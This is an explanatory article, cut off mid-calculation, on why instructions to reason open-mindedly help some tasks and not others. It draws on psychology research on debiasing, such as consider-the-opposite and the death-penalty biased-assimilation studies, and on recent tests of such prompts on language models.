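# Why instructions to reason open-mindedly help some tasks and not others

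## What open-minded reasoning instructions are and how their effects are measured

Open-minded reasoning instructions are requests to doubt a first view, to consider the opposite conclusion, or simply to be unbiased. Psychologists have tried them on people for decades, and researchers have more recently tried them on language models. The results vary a good deal with the task.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game where they had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers, such as "all odd". To test a guess, the model proposes a new triple and learns whether it fits. Some models were also advised either to try triples that are opposite in some respect to the last one, or to look for two complementary rules at once. Among the six models that wrote out a long stretch of reasoning before each move, the advice raised the share of games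 solved from 42% to 56% on average. Models that answered straight away gained little or nothing.

Someone weighing a moral view has no such test to run. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction to "consider the possibility that you may be wrong" on models reasoning about posts from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state strongly held opinions and invite counterarguments. With the instruction, the models still tended to move further towards the view they had favoured at the start, about as much as without it. On questions about future events, the instruction reduced this tendency somewhat, but across all the study's tasks its effect was small and not statistically significant.

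The contrast is hard to explain from these two studies alone, because the number game and the forum differ in several ways, and so do the instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues told the models what to do, while He and colleagues told them only what attitude to take.

### Bias, and what it departs from

To show that an instruction reduced a bias, researchers must first specify what an unbiased answer would look like. *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) defines a bias as a systematic departure from a stated standard, as distinct from random error. For example, a bathroom scale is biased if it reads two kilograms heavy every morning, but only imprecise if it reads a little high on some days and a little low on others.

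The standard for judging an answer depends on the question. An estimate of a city's population can be compared with the true figure. Probability judgments can be held to several standards, including coherence. For example, a person who gives one competitor a 60% chance of winning and a rival 70% has made a mistake, whoever wins. Decisions are harder to judge because the right answer usually depends on what the decision maker values, so researchers mostly check whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. Moral questions raise the same difficulty, and a researcher who wants to call an answer biased generally has to look at how the person reached it.

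Confirmation bias comes up often in this literature. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to an existing belief, expectation or hypothesis. For example, someone who has decided that a colleague is lazy notices when the colleague arrives late but forgets the evenings they stayed late to work. Because the definition covers both seeking and interpreting evidence, an instruction might reduce the bias in one but not the other.

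Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, often calls this "myside bias." Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, describes an experiment by Perkins and colleagues in which students wrote down their thoughts on public questions, such as whether more money would improve schools. Most gave more arguments for their own side. When the experimenters asked them to try harder to think of arguments on each side, they added very few for their own side and many for the other, which they had already known but had not looked for.

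Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they saw beforehand, called the anchor. For example, a shopper will tend to think a jacket is worth more if its crossed-out price is $300 than if it is $150. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described adjustment from an anchor as one of three mental shortcuts that usually work well but lead to systematic and predictable errors.

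### Actively open-minded thinking

Many of the instructions aim, more or less explicitly, at what Baron calls actively open-minded thinking, which means searching for evidence and goals that count against one's favoured conclusion and giving them fair weight. The idea rests on his description of thinking, in *Thinking and Deciding*, as search and inference. A student with one free slot in her timetable searches for possibilities (the courses she could take), evidence (a friend says one course is interesting but has a twenty-page paper) and goals (she remembers that she wanted a light term). In the inference step, she uses the evidence to judge each possibility stronger or weaker, given her goals. Goals can even reverse the effect of a piece of evidence. A car's weight counts in its favour for a buyer who cares about safety but against it for one who cares about fuel.

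Baron's shortest statement of how to avoid errors in thinking, in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Talk About Teaching*, is "thorough and fair search, fair inference, and appropriate confidence". Search is fair when it helps to tell the possibilities apart. Looking for more reasons to choose an option is wasted effort if one will choose it anyway. Inference is fair when it does not favour possibilities merely because they are already strong. Confidence should rise with how much someone has searched and how strongly the evidence favours one possibility over the others.

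Searching takes time and effort, and in Baron's account a person should stop when the likely benefit of continuing no longer justifies them. A well-examined view can deserve high confidence, so open-minded reasoning does not require constant doubt. An instruction to "doubt yourself" therefore captures at most part of the idea, and it may be the wrong part for a reasoner who has already searched thoroughly.

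Psychologists also measure actively open-minded thinking as a trait, usually with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether people should take account of evidence against their beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that high scorers do better on many reasoning problems, often even after allowing for cognitive ability. Yet the scores do not predict who avoids myside bias, which is the concept's main concern. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* likewise found no significant link between higher scores and lower myside bias, and mentions one proposed explanation, that the trait helps with weakly held beliefs but not strong ones. If people who endorse open-mindedness are no better at it on views they care about, reminding someone to be open-minded may not help much there either. This inference is loose, because having a trait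 is different from following an instruction.

### From a reminder to a training course

Attempts to reduce bias, called debiasing, range from a single sentence to months of teaching. *Debiasing Through Observational Learning* repeats Fischhoff's 1982 list of methods: warn people that they may be biased, describe the direction of the bias, give them feedback, or train them with extensive coaching. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) describe debiasing as a continuum from repackaging information to teaching new ways of thinking about it.

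The most basic instruction is a general appeal to be unbiased, critical or open-minded, with no guidance on what to do differently. It takes almost no effort to give, but it leaves people to work out for themselves where they are biased, and *Debiasing Decisions* notes that people are generally unaware of how biased they are.

Some instructions give a specific step, such as listing reasons why the first answer could be wrong. The best known is "consider the opposite", which asks people to imagine the contrary result or find reasons for the contrary conclusion. Baron (1993), in *Why teach thinking?*, reviews experiments that compared up to four conditions, in which people received no special instruction or were asked to think of reasons why their initial judgment might be right, reasons why it might be wrong, or both. Typically, performance improved only when people had to give reasons against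 their initial judgment. Doing so reduced extreme confidence in answers to factual questions, business students' optimism about job offers, and the tendency to claim after an event that one would have predicted it. Asking for supporting reasons had no effect, which Baron attributes to people thinking of them anyway.

Training courses require the most resources of these interventions. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of such teaching, with 10,941 participants. The University of Queensland's announcement of the review (2025) quoted one of its researchers as saying that hands-on practice with feedback is more effective than lessons that just explain what bias is. A further test of either kind of training is transfer, meaning improvement on tasks or biases that the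 training did not use.

All of these methods try to change the reasoner, but it is also possible to change the situation. For example, an employer can make a diversified portfolio the default pension plan for new staff, and many will end up with a sensible choice without thinking any differently. The success of such a change is little evidence of whether an instruction to think differently works.

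Instructions to a language model are text, placed either in the prompt, which the model responds to, or in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave. Either can contain a general appeal or a specific step, so an instruction's place on the ladder depends on its wording, not on where it appears. He and colleagues put a general appeal in the system prompt, while Jhaveri and colleagues wrote specific steps into the rules of the game.

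Fine-tuning is a model's closest equivalent to a training course. It is further training that changes the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, so that the behaviour no longer needs a prompt. For example, Jhaveri and colleagues collected the moves models made under the "try the opposite" instruction, then trained models to make such moves without the instruction.

Models also differ in how much they write before answering. Chain of thought means having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, often by adding a line such as "let's think step by step" to the prompt. Thinking mode is a setting that makes a model write a long reasoning trace before answering, even without being asked.

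### Three things an instruction can change

"The instruction worked" can mean that the reasoner did something different, that the measured bias shrank, or that the answers became more accurate. Studies often treat these as the same result, but one can occur without the others. A juror who writes a paragraph for the other side as instructed, then returns the same verdict with the same confidence, has done something different without becoming less biased or more accurate.

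A bias can shrink while accuracy stays the same. In an invented example, a jar holds 500 beans. Half of a class sees the number 100 before guessing how many beans there are, and the other half sees 1,000. Everyone who saw 100 guesses 400, and everyone who saw 1,000 guesses 600. The gap of 200 between the groups measures the effect of the anchor, the number they saw first, and every guess is off by 100. A second class does the same exercise, but the teacher has the students list reasons why the number they saw might mislead them before they guess.

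| | Low-anchor guess | High-anchor guess | Gap (bias) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 400 | 600 | 200 | 100 |
| Reasons against the anchor | 580 | 620 | 40 | 100 |

The students' bias has fallen by four-fifths because they stopped relying on the number, but their average error has not changed because they learned nothing about beans. Baron made the general point in 1993 that good thinking cannot help much when specific knowledge is lacking.

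The number game produced a similar result. Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias with the I:C ratio, the number of tests that contradict the model's current hypothesis divided by the number that fit it. A higher ratio means less bias. When Llama-3.3-70B had to look for two complementary rules, its ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.53, but it solved one fewer game out of 80. Accuracy can also improve while the bias gets worse. With thinking mode switched on and no advice about bias, the small model Qwen3-8B solved 21% of games, up from 6%, while its ratio fell from 0.35 to 0.15.

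Value-laden questions, whose answers depend partly on what someone considers good or fair, may have no correct answer to measure accuracy against. The Martingale Score (He et al.) is useful for these questions because it doesn't require an answer key. It measures how far a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its later belief changes. A low score doesn't necessarily indicate good judgment, since a model that never changed its beliefs would get a zero, the best possible score.

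For forecasts, where the world eventually supplies the answer, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

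Self-doubt can also worsen a forecaster's score. Suppose the events she calls 90% likely happen nine times in ten, which gives her an average score of 0.09 on them. If an instruction to doubt herself makes her say 70% instead, she sounds more open-minded, but her average worsens to 0.13 because she had no overconfidence to correct.

### What might predict the result

Five features might explain where these instructions help. The first is feedback, which is information from outside the reasoner that shows whether a guess, test or answer was right. The second is whether the question has a right answer that informed people would agree on. The third is value content, the degree to which the answer depends on what someone considers good or fair as well as on facts. The fourth is specificity, or how precisely the instruction describes what to do. The fifth is knowledge or skill that the reasoner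 already has and could use if prompted to look for it.

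## What theories of bias correction predict

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of when people can correct a bias, and each has consequences for what an instruction can achieve. The accounts differ mainly over why correction fails. People may not know they are biased, may not try hard enough, may lack a rule they need, or may never find out they were mistaken.

### Four conditions for a correction

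Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out one of the best-known accounts of bias correction in 1994. They used "mental contamination" to mean unwanted judgments, emotions or behaviour that come from mental processes people are unaware of or cannot control. According to the summary in Kenyon and Beaulac's *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing* (2014), Wilson and Brekke held that people can correct it only if they are aware of the unwanted process, want to correct it, know the direction and size of the bias, and have enough control and mental resources to adjust their response.

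Suppose a teacher is marking an essay by the best pupil in the class. The essay deserves 70, but the pupil's reputation raises the teacher's first impression to 76. A teacher who is unaware of this effect writes down 76. So does one who knows about it but doesn't much care about the mark on a practice essay.

A teacher who knows about the bias and wants to correct it still has to guess how far it has shifted the mark. Taking off two points leaves 74, which is still too high. Taking off fifteen leaves 61, which is further from the right mark than the original was. A teacher who mistakes the direction of the bias, and worries about being too hard on good pupils, might raise the mark to 80. Control can also fail, because a teacher marking the ninetieth script at midnight may be too tired to separate the argument from the name at the top.

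A general appeal such as "be unbiased" may make the teacher more alert and more willing to correct, but it doesn't specify the direction or size of the correction. Its effects should therefore vary widely. Wilson and Brekke found such variation when they reviewed experiments that warned people about a biasing influence. According to their summary, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), the warnings sometimes eliminated the bias, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes had no effect.

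Under- and overcorrection can cancel out on average even when every individual judgment is wrong. If half of a group of teachers give the essay 64 and the other half give it 76, their mean is the correct 70, but every mark is off by six points. Comparing only group means would make the correction look completely successful. According to the post, economists might take such a mixture of errors as evidence of rationality, presumably because the errors cancel out.

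To test the account, researchers could give one group a general warning and tell another group the direction and rough size of the bias. Individual errors should shrink more in the second group. The researchers would need to measure the four conditions beforehand, because any failure could easily be explained afterwards by assuming that one was missing.

Awareness is also hard to produce. Kenyon and Beaulac describe work by Baruch Fischhoff on hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one saw it coming. Explaining the bias to people and asking them to avoid it did little to reduce it, and getting them to value accuracy didn't help much either. One reason may be that people can accept that they are generally prone to a bias and still believe they are not showing it now. If they ask themselves "am I being fair?" and their bias leads them to answer yes, they can even become more convinced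 of their view.

### A reminder that reversed the bias

Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, produced an overcorrection in the laboratory. They used priming, which means exposing people to words or ideas that may influence a later judgment. Students listened to ten tones, judged whether each was high or low, and wrote down the word that came before it. For some students, four of the words meant something like "friendly" or "helpful". For others, the four words meant something like "dishonourable".

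After an unrelated number task, half of the students answered four questions about the tones and words, such as how many words had been adjectives. The questions reminded them of the earlier task without mentioning bias or asking them to correct anything. All the students then heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant who gives exam questions to a friend in danger of failing, which could be seen as helpful or dishonest. They rated how likeable Thomas was on a nine-point scale, shown here so that higher numbers are more favourable.

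| | After friendly words | After dishonest words |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 6.10 | 4.95 |
| Reminder | 5.60 | 6.95 |

Without the reminder, the words biased the ratings towards their own meaning, and students who had seen the friendly words liked Thomas 1.15 points more than those who had seen the dishonest ones. With the reminder, the students who had seen the dishonest words liked him more, by 1.35 points. The words had no bearing on Thomas, so an unbiased group would have shown no gap in either row.

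Strack and colleagues had not predicted the reversal. They suggest that students realised the words might have influenced them, guessed in which direction, and overcorrected. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because each group had about twenty students and psychologists have since had trouble repeating some well-known priming effects. When students described Thomas in their own words, the reminder removed the priming effect but did not reverse it.

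The paper also mentions a mock trial with a similar result. Jurors who saw incriminating evidence and then learned that it was invalid judged the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen the evidence.

Strack and colleagues distinguish two ways of correcting a judgment. People can judge again using information the bias has not affected, or they can keep their original impression and shift their answer against the bias. Shifting the answer requires an estimate of the bias. It also leaves the impression unchanged, so the bias should still affect related judgments. For example, a student who adjusts Thomas's likeability rating might still be reluctant to lend him money.

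Theories of bias correction give a reason to expect "consider the opposite" to help more than a warning about bias, because it leads people to consider reasons for the contrary conclusion, while a warning mostly leaves them to shift their answer. Researchers could test whether people have weighed new reasons or only shifted their answer by asking about a related judgment that the instruction did not mention.

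### Matching the remedy to the error

Hal Arkes argued in 1991 that the right remedy for an error depends on its source. Maule and Maule (2016) describe his three classes of error in *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*. One class, strategy-based errors, comes from using an inferior method, often because it takes less effort, as when someone rents the first acceptable flat without looking at others. Arkes's remedy is to make the outcome matter more to people or to ask them to justify their choice.

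Association-based errors arise because one thought brings related thoughts to mind. People who have imagined an outcome later judge it more likely because they can easily recall things that fit it. Trying harder helps little if the extra effort goes into the same one-sided thoughts. Maule and Maule report that incentives and warnings are ineffective against such errors, and that considering the opposite is more promising. Mussweiler and colleagues, for example, used contrary reasons to counter anchoring.

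Arkes's remaining class, psychophysically based errors, comes from how people perceive amounts relative to a reference point. Saving £10 on a £20 lamp feels like more than saving £10 on a £900 sofa. Remedies for these errors change the comparison. *An indirect debiasing method* lists changing a person's reference point and presenting losses as gains. Maule and Maule find mixed evidence on whether getting people to think in terms of both gains and losses reduces framing effects, in which a choice depends on the wording of the options.

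If Arkes is right, a general appeal to think carefully should help mainly with errors that come from cutting corners. An experiment could compare paying people for accuracy with asking them for reasons their answer might be wrong, on one task where people cut corners and another where an early suggestion skews what comes to mind. Payment should help more on the first task, and asking for contrary reasons should help more on the second.

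It is difficult to decide which class a bias belongs to. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* notes that later research has complicated the picture and that a bias such as confirmation bias can have several interacting causes. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends different remedies for those two biases in medicine, but its two lists of remedies share a good deal, including getting clinicians to think of other diagnoses.

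Researchers have not agreed on how to classify biases, according to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* The paper suggests paying more attention to mechanisms, such as whether an intervention increases effort or forces people to re-examine their beliefs. This approach keeps much of what is useful in Arkes's account, and researchers can test it without first classifying every bias.

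### When the reasoner lacks the rule

Extra effort also doesn't help when people don't know how to work out a better answer, and a reminder to override intuition doesn't give them that knowledge. The psychologist Keith Stanovich calls the rules, procedures and knowledge that people can use to solve a problem "mindware". In his account, avoiding an intuitive mistake requires noticing that the first answer may be wrong, holding it back, and having the mindware to find a better one.

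Soll and colleagues give the example of people who delay saving for retirement partly because they think investments grow linearly. An investment of £1,000 at 7% a year grows to about £15,000 in 40 years. Someone who doesn't know about compound interest adds £70 for each year and gets £3,800. If told to slow down and distrust their gut, they will probably check the addition and get £3,800 again.

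Maule and Maule cite Richard Larrick's similar objection that making people more involved in a task works only if they already know the best strategy for it. They also describe a study by Fennema and Perkins, which found that people who had taken finance, accounting or management courses were less likely to let sunk costs (money or effort already spent that can't be recovered) influence their decisions. People who choose such courses may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that taught a random half of a group to ignore sunk costs.

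Reminders should help most when people know a rule but haven't thought to use it. The students in the experiment by Perkins and colleagues were roughly in this position, because they already knew arguments for the other side. Reminders should do nothing for people who don't know the rule and little for people who already apply it. Researchers could check this by giving a short quiz on the rule before the instruction.

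### Whether the world corrects mistakes

Robin Hogarth, who studied how people acquire intuitions, distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is prompt and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. His best-known example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician with a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions kept coming true.

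Telling this physician to consider that he might be wrong probably would not have helped much, because his record was excellent. He needed to change the feedback he was getting, for example by washing his hands or by leaving some patients unexamined and seeing what happened to them.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied biases, and Gary Klein, who studied expert intuition, applied a similar idea in 2009. They concluded that intuition is trustworthy when a situation contains regular cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. For example, the fire commanders Klein studied usually thought of a single plan, based on patterns learned over more than a decade, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. Asking such a commander for several reasons against the plan could take time and add little.

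The number game that Jhaveri and colleagues used has a feature of a kind learning environment, in that every test gets an immediate and truthful answer, but a player's choice of tests can make those answers misleading. A player who believes the rule is "even numbers" and tries only even triples will always hear "yes", even if the real rule is "any whole numbers". An instruction to try an opposite triple can fix this, because the next answer may contradict the guess. Hogarth's distinction therefore predicts that the same instruction will improve accuracy more when the reasoner can test the alternative and learn the result. Researchers could test this by withholding the answers from half of the players.

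### When more reasons make things worse

Even a specific step can backfire if it requires too much. In two experiments in *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students were told who had won, but not all of them were told the same winner. They then listed either two or ten ways the war might have turned out differently.

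The first experiment had 56 students. Those who did not know the outcome gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance of winning on average. Students who knew the outcome and listed two thoughts gave the losing side 45%, which was not significantly different from 55%. Those who were asked to list ten thoughts gave it 24%. They listed about seven on average, more than three times as many as the students who listed two, but were less convinced by them.

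In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the actual winner would have seemed beforehand. This experiment added a group who knew the outcome but listed no thoughts. Students who did not know the outcome gave an average of 48%, while the added group gave 58%, a difference that reflects the ordinary hindsight bias. The average was 54% among students asked for two thoughts and 68% among those asked for ten. The result for ten thoughts is firmer, because the group that listed two did not differ significantly from the group that listed none.

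On a seven-point scale, the students' median difficulty rating was 3 for listing two thoughts and 6 for listing ten. Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty of finding alternatives as a sign that there weren't many. A simpler explanation is that the later thoughts on a long list are worse, so the whole list looks unconvincing.

Two later papers make felt difficulty a more plausible explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except when participants attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, participants contracted their brow muscles while considering other outcomes, which adds a feeling of effort without adding weak reasons to a list. This also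 made the known outcome seem more likely.

The number of reasons at which this happens probably depends on the person. Few students know much about the Gurkha war, but a military historian might easily think of ten reasons. If the backfire is caused by how difficult the task feels, the historian should not show it.

### What carries over to language models

Stanovich's point about missing rules applies most directly to language models. A prompt can lead a model to use a method it learned in training, but a general appeal to reason open-mindedly cannot supply one it never learned. Researchers can check whether a model knows a method by asking it to use that method on simple problems, before testing whether a reminder improves its performance on harder ones.

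Hogarth's distinction also applies to models, though feedback during a conversation can improve only a model's later answers in that conversation. A lasting improvement requires fine-tuning or a stored record that the model can use next time.

Wilson and Brekke's conditions apply partly to models. A prompt can state that a bias exists, along with its direction and rough size. Motivation is harder to match because a model has no wages or reputation at stake in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalents are how reliably the model follows instructions and how much reasoning it writes before answering. Arkes's remedy for low effort therefore becomes allowing more reasoning rather than offering a reward. Control remains a problem because a misleading number in the prompt can still affect the answer after a warning to ignore it. A model can also overcorrect without any wish to appear fair.

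The backfire that Sanna and colleagues found is the least likely to carry over to language models, because it depends on how hard the task feels. Models have no established equivalent of that feeling, and they can usually write a tenth reason about as easily as a second. When a person struggles to find reasons, that is some evidence that good ones are scarce. A model that can write ten plausible reasons against almost anything might make the opposite mistake and give up a correct answer because the list looks impressive.

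### Predictions

- Stating the direction and rough size of a bias will reduce individual errors more than a general warning, in people and in models.
- A warning that brings in no new evidence will sometimes push a judgment too far, and will leave related judgments biased.
- Payment or accountability will help people most where they have cut corners. Contrary reasons will help most where an early suggestion has skewed what comes to mind.
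- A reminder will help reasoners who know the relevant rule but are not using it, and will do nothing for those who lack it.
- The same instruction will improve accuracy more when the reasoner can test an alternative and see the result.
- People will benefit more from a request for a few contrary reasons than for many, unless the reasons come easily. Felt difficulty gives no reason to expect this pattern in language models.

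## Judging evidence on the death penalty

Research on capital punishment provides the best-known evidence that a specific step can work where a general appeal fails. Psychologists gave participants studies on whether the death penalty deters murder and checked whether participants rated a study more highly when they liked its conclusion.

### Mixed evidence and divided readers

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argued that people with strong opinions accept evidence for their own side too easily and look for faults in evidence against it. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found it doesn't.

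Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, describe the procedure, which they later repeated. Students first saw a card with only a study's result and reported whether their views had changed. They then read about the study's method and what critics thought of it, rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, and again reported any change. Then they did the same with the other study.

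One of the invented studies followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. Some students read that the comparison over time supported deterrence, and others read the opposite. A real difference in quality between the two methods therefore can't explain why the two camps disagreed.

Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that favoured deterrence as more convincing than the other one, by an average of 3.2 points on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. This tendency to rate evidence more favourably when it agrees with one's beliefs is called biased assimilation. After reading the same two studies, supporters also said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable. Lord, Ross and Lepper called this attitude polarisation.

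At first, when the students had seen only the results, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment reported moving in the direction of each finding. Supporters said the study against deterrence had made them 0.7 points less favourable to capital punishment, but after reading about its method and the criticisms, they said it had made them 0.7 points more favourable. The details seem to have given them grounds for rejecting a result they had initially taken into account.

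Later work supports this interpretation. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them to be weaker.

### Two ways of asking for fairness

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, reran the death-penalty experiment to compare two instructions, both quoted in Stafford's *How to overcome bias* (2017). One was a general appeal that asked participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as "a judge or juror" who had to weigh the evidence "in a fair and impartial manner".

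The other instruction, which didn't mention fairness, told participants to ask themselves "at each step" whether they "would have made the same high or low evaluations" if "exactly the same study" had "produced results on the other side of the issue". For example, a supporter of capital punishment who thinks a study used too few states has to ask whether she would have minded that if the study had found that executions prevent murders.

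According to Stafford, participants who received the general appeal were as biased as those in the original experiment. Supporters still thought the evidence favoured the death penalty, and opponents still thought it favoured abolition. Participants who considered the opposite did not rate studies that supported their view more highly than those that opposed it, and their views did not become more extreme.

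The second experiment looked at how people test an impression of someone's personality. Someone checking whether a new colleague is outgoing might ask what she enjoys about parties. Even a shy colleague can probably think of something, and her answer will make her sound outgoing. Asking when she prefers to be alone could give the opposite impression. Lord, Lepper and Preston again found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than asking them to be fair and unbiased.

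Lord and colleagues had 150 participants across the two experiments, which is few for several conditions. But they prompted people to consider the opposite in two ways, with an explicit instruction or reading material that brought the opposite possibility to mind. The strategy did better than the general appeal in both experiments.

A desire to please the researchers does not easily explain this result. The general appeal made it more obvious what the researchers hoped to see, so it should have worked at least as well if participants were only trying to please them.

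### Why the general appeal failed

Stafford suggests that people might rate evidence unfairly because they want their side to be right, or because they want the truth but fail to ask the right questions about what they read. The general appeal addresses the first problem and considering the opposite addresses the second, so Stafford concludes that participants already wanted to be fair and needed a method for doing so.

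A reader can judge two studies by different standards without saying anything false. In the materials that Guess and Coppock used, one study compared ten pairs of neighbouring states and found that in eight pairs, the state with the death penalty had the higher murder rate. Critics objected that a different ten pairs might have given the opposite result. The objection is reasonable, so a supporter of capital punishment who asks herself whether she is being fair can honestly answer that she has found a real weakness. She is less likely to notice that she didn't object to the same weakness in the study she agreed with.

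Imagining the opposite result also gives her an idea of the direction and size of her bias, which are among the things Wilson and Brekke thought people need to know to correct a bias. If she rates the study −2 but realises she would have rated it +1 had it found a deterrent effect, the three-point gap is a rough estimate of how much the conclusion affected her rating.

The personality experiment makes it harder to blame the bias entirely on strong feelings, because few people care whether a stranger is outgoing. But motives could still have mattered in the death-penalty experiment even though the general appeal to be impartial failed, because such an appeal may not change how much people want their side to win.

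*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* mentions two other explanations of why considering the opposite worked. People who have thought of a contrary possibility may compromise between it and their first view, or they may feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle of the scale. Either response would make ratings more moderate even if nobody had read the methods more carefully.

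Researchers could check this by putting a serious flaw in one of the studies, such as a miscalculated murder rate. People who apply the same standard to both sides should rate the flawed study lower, whichever side it supports, while those who are only choosing ratings near the middle of the scale would rate both studies similarly.

### What later studies repeated

Biased assimilation itself has held up well. In 2014, Guess and Coppock recruited 118 people online and gave them the mixed evidence in the same format, with the same question wording. They used the −8 to 8 scale somewhat differently from the Stanford students, but supporters and opponents of the death penalty disagreed in the same way.

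| Average rating of how convincing each study was | Study finding deterrence | Study finding no deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, 2014 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, 2014 | −1.5 | 0.7 |

The bias also appears on other topics. Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, asked 662 students in Austria to judge two invented studies of violent video games. Students who believed that such games increase aggression gave the study that agreed with them 4.71 out of 7 and the other 3.21. Sceptics gave the same two studies 3.36 and 4.15, respectively. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation in four studies of two controversial issues.

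Attitude polarisation has fared worse, and the result depends on how researchers measure it. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how much their views had changed, instead of asking for their views again and comparing the answers. Miller and colleagues and Guess and Coppock also found polarisation when they asked people to report their own change on capital punishment. But Guess and Coppock report that, among five earlier sets of replications, none that measured views before and after found polarisation.

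Greitemeyer used both measures on the same people. Believers said they had become slightly more convinced that violent games increase aggression, but their average rating of the effect fell from 2.42 to 2.02 on a scale from −5 to 5. Sceptics said they had become less convinced, but their average rating rose from −0.97 to −0.65. Both groups' ratings therefore moved towards the middle, which is the opposite of polarisation. Some of this movement may be an artefact, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Perhaps people who have just defended their view against an unwelcome study feel more sure of it, and report that feeling as a change of opinion.

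A few people do seem to become more extreme. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated people who moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one from those who started out neutral and then formed an opinion. They counted only the first group as polarised, and found that such polarisation was infrequent. In *Confronting core issues*, researchers used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each participant's most deeply held positions. They found polarisation only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

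Guess and Coppock also object that all 48 students in the original experiment read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group to show the evidence's effect. In their own experiment, they randomly varied how many studies people read for and against deterrence. According to the paper's *Errata*, 686 people took part. Each additional study against deterrence lowered support for capital punishment among its supporters by about 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. The other three effects (of studies against deterrence on opponents, and of studies in favour on either group) were also in the direction of the evidence, but were too small to distinguish from zero.

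The 1984 experiment followed the 1979 procedure, so its finding that considering the opposite prevented polarisation probably rests on participants' own reports of how their views had changed. The instruction may have removed a change that people only thought had happened. Its effect on their ratings of the studies is more interesting, because the bias in those ratings is well established.

Nobody appears to have published a large direct replication of the 1984 intervention. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) tested the same strategy of asking people to consider the opposite, and also tried teaching them about bias and appealing to social norms. It is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers had results. The control group preferred to read material from their own side and rated it more favourably. None of the three approaches significantly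 reduced the bias in ratings, though the appeal to social norms did reduce the bias in what people chose to read.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect, and small differences in wording or attention could affect the result. But the evidence that people judge studies in favour of their own views is now much stronger than the evidence that considering the opposite stops them.

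### Fair ratings and correct conclusions

The death-penalty experiments measure whether people apply the same standard to evidence on both sides. They can't show whether anyone ended up with a more accurate view of deterrence, because the researchers invented the studies that participants read. A participant could also rate both studies equally and misunderstand both. Support for capital punishment also depends on values, so someone can believe that executions deter murder and still oppose them, or doubt that they deter anyone and support them as just punishment.

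It may sometimes be reasonable to rate the two studies differently. If someone already has good evidence for a conclusion, a study that contradicts it is more likely to contain a mistake than one that supports it. Suppose a criminologist has good reasons to be 90% sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder. She thinks half of all studies on the subject are sound and reach the right answer 80% of the time, while the other half are so flawed that their results are no better than a coin toss.

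Before she knows its result, she gives any study a 50% chance of being sound. If it finds no deterrent effect, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, raises this to about 60%:

(0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.60

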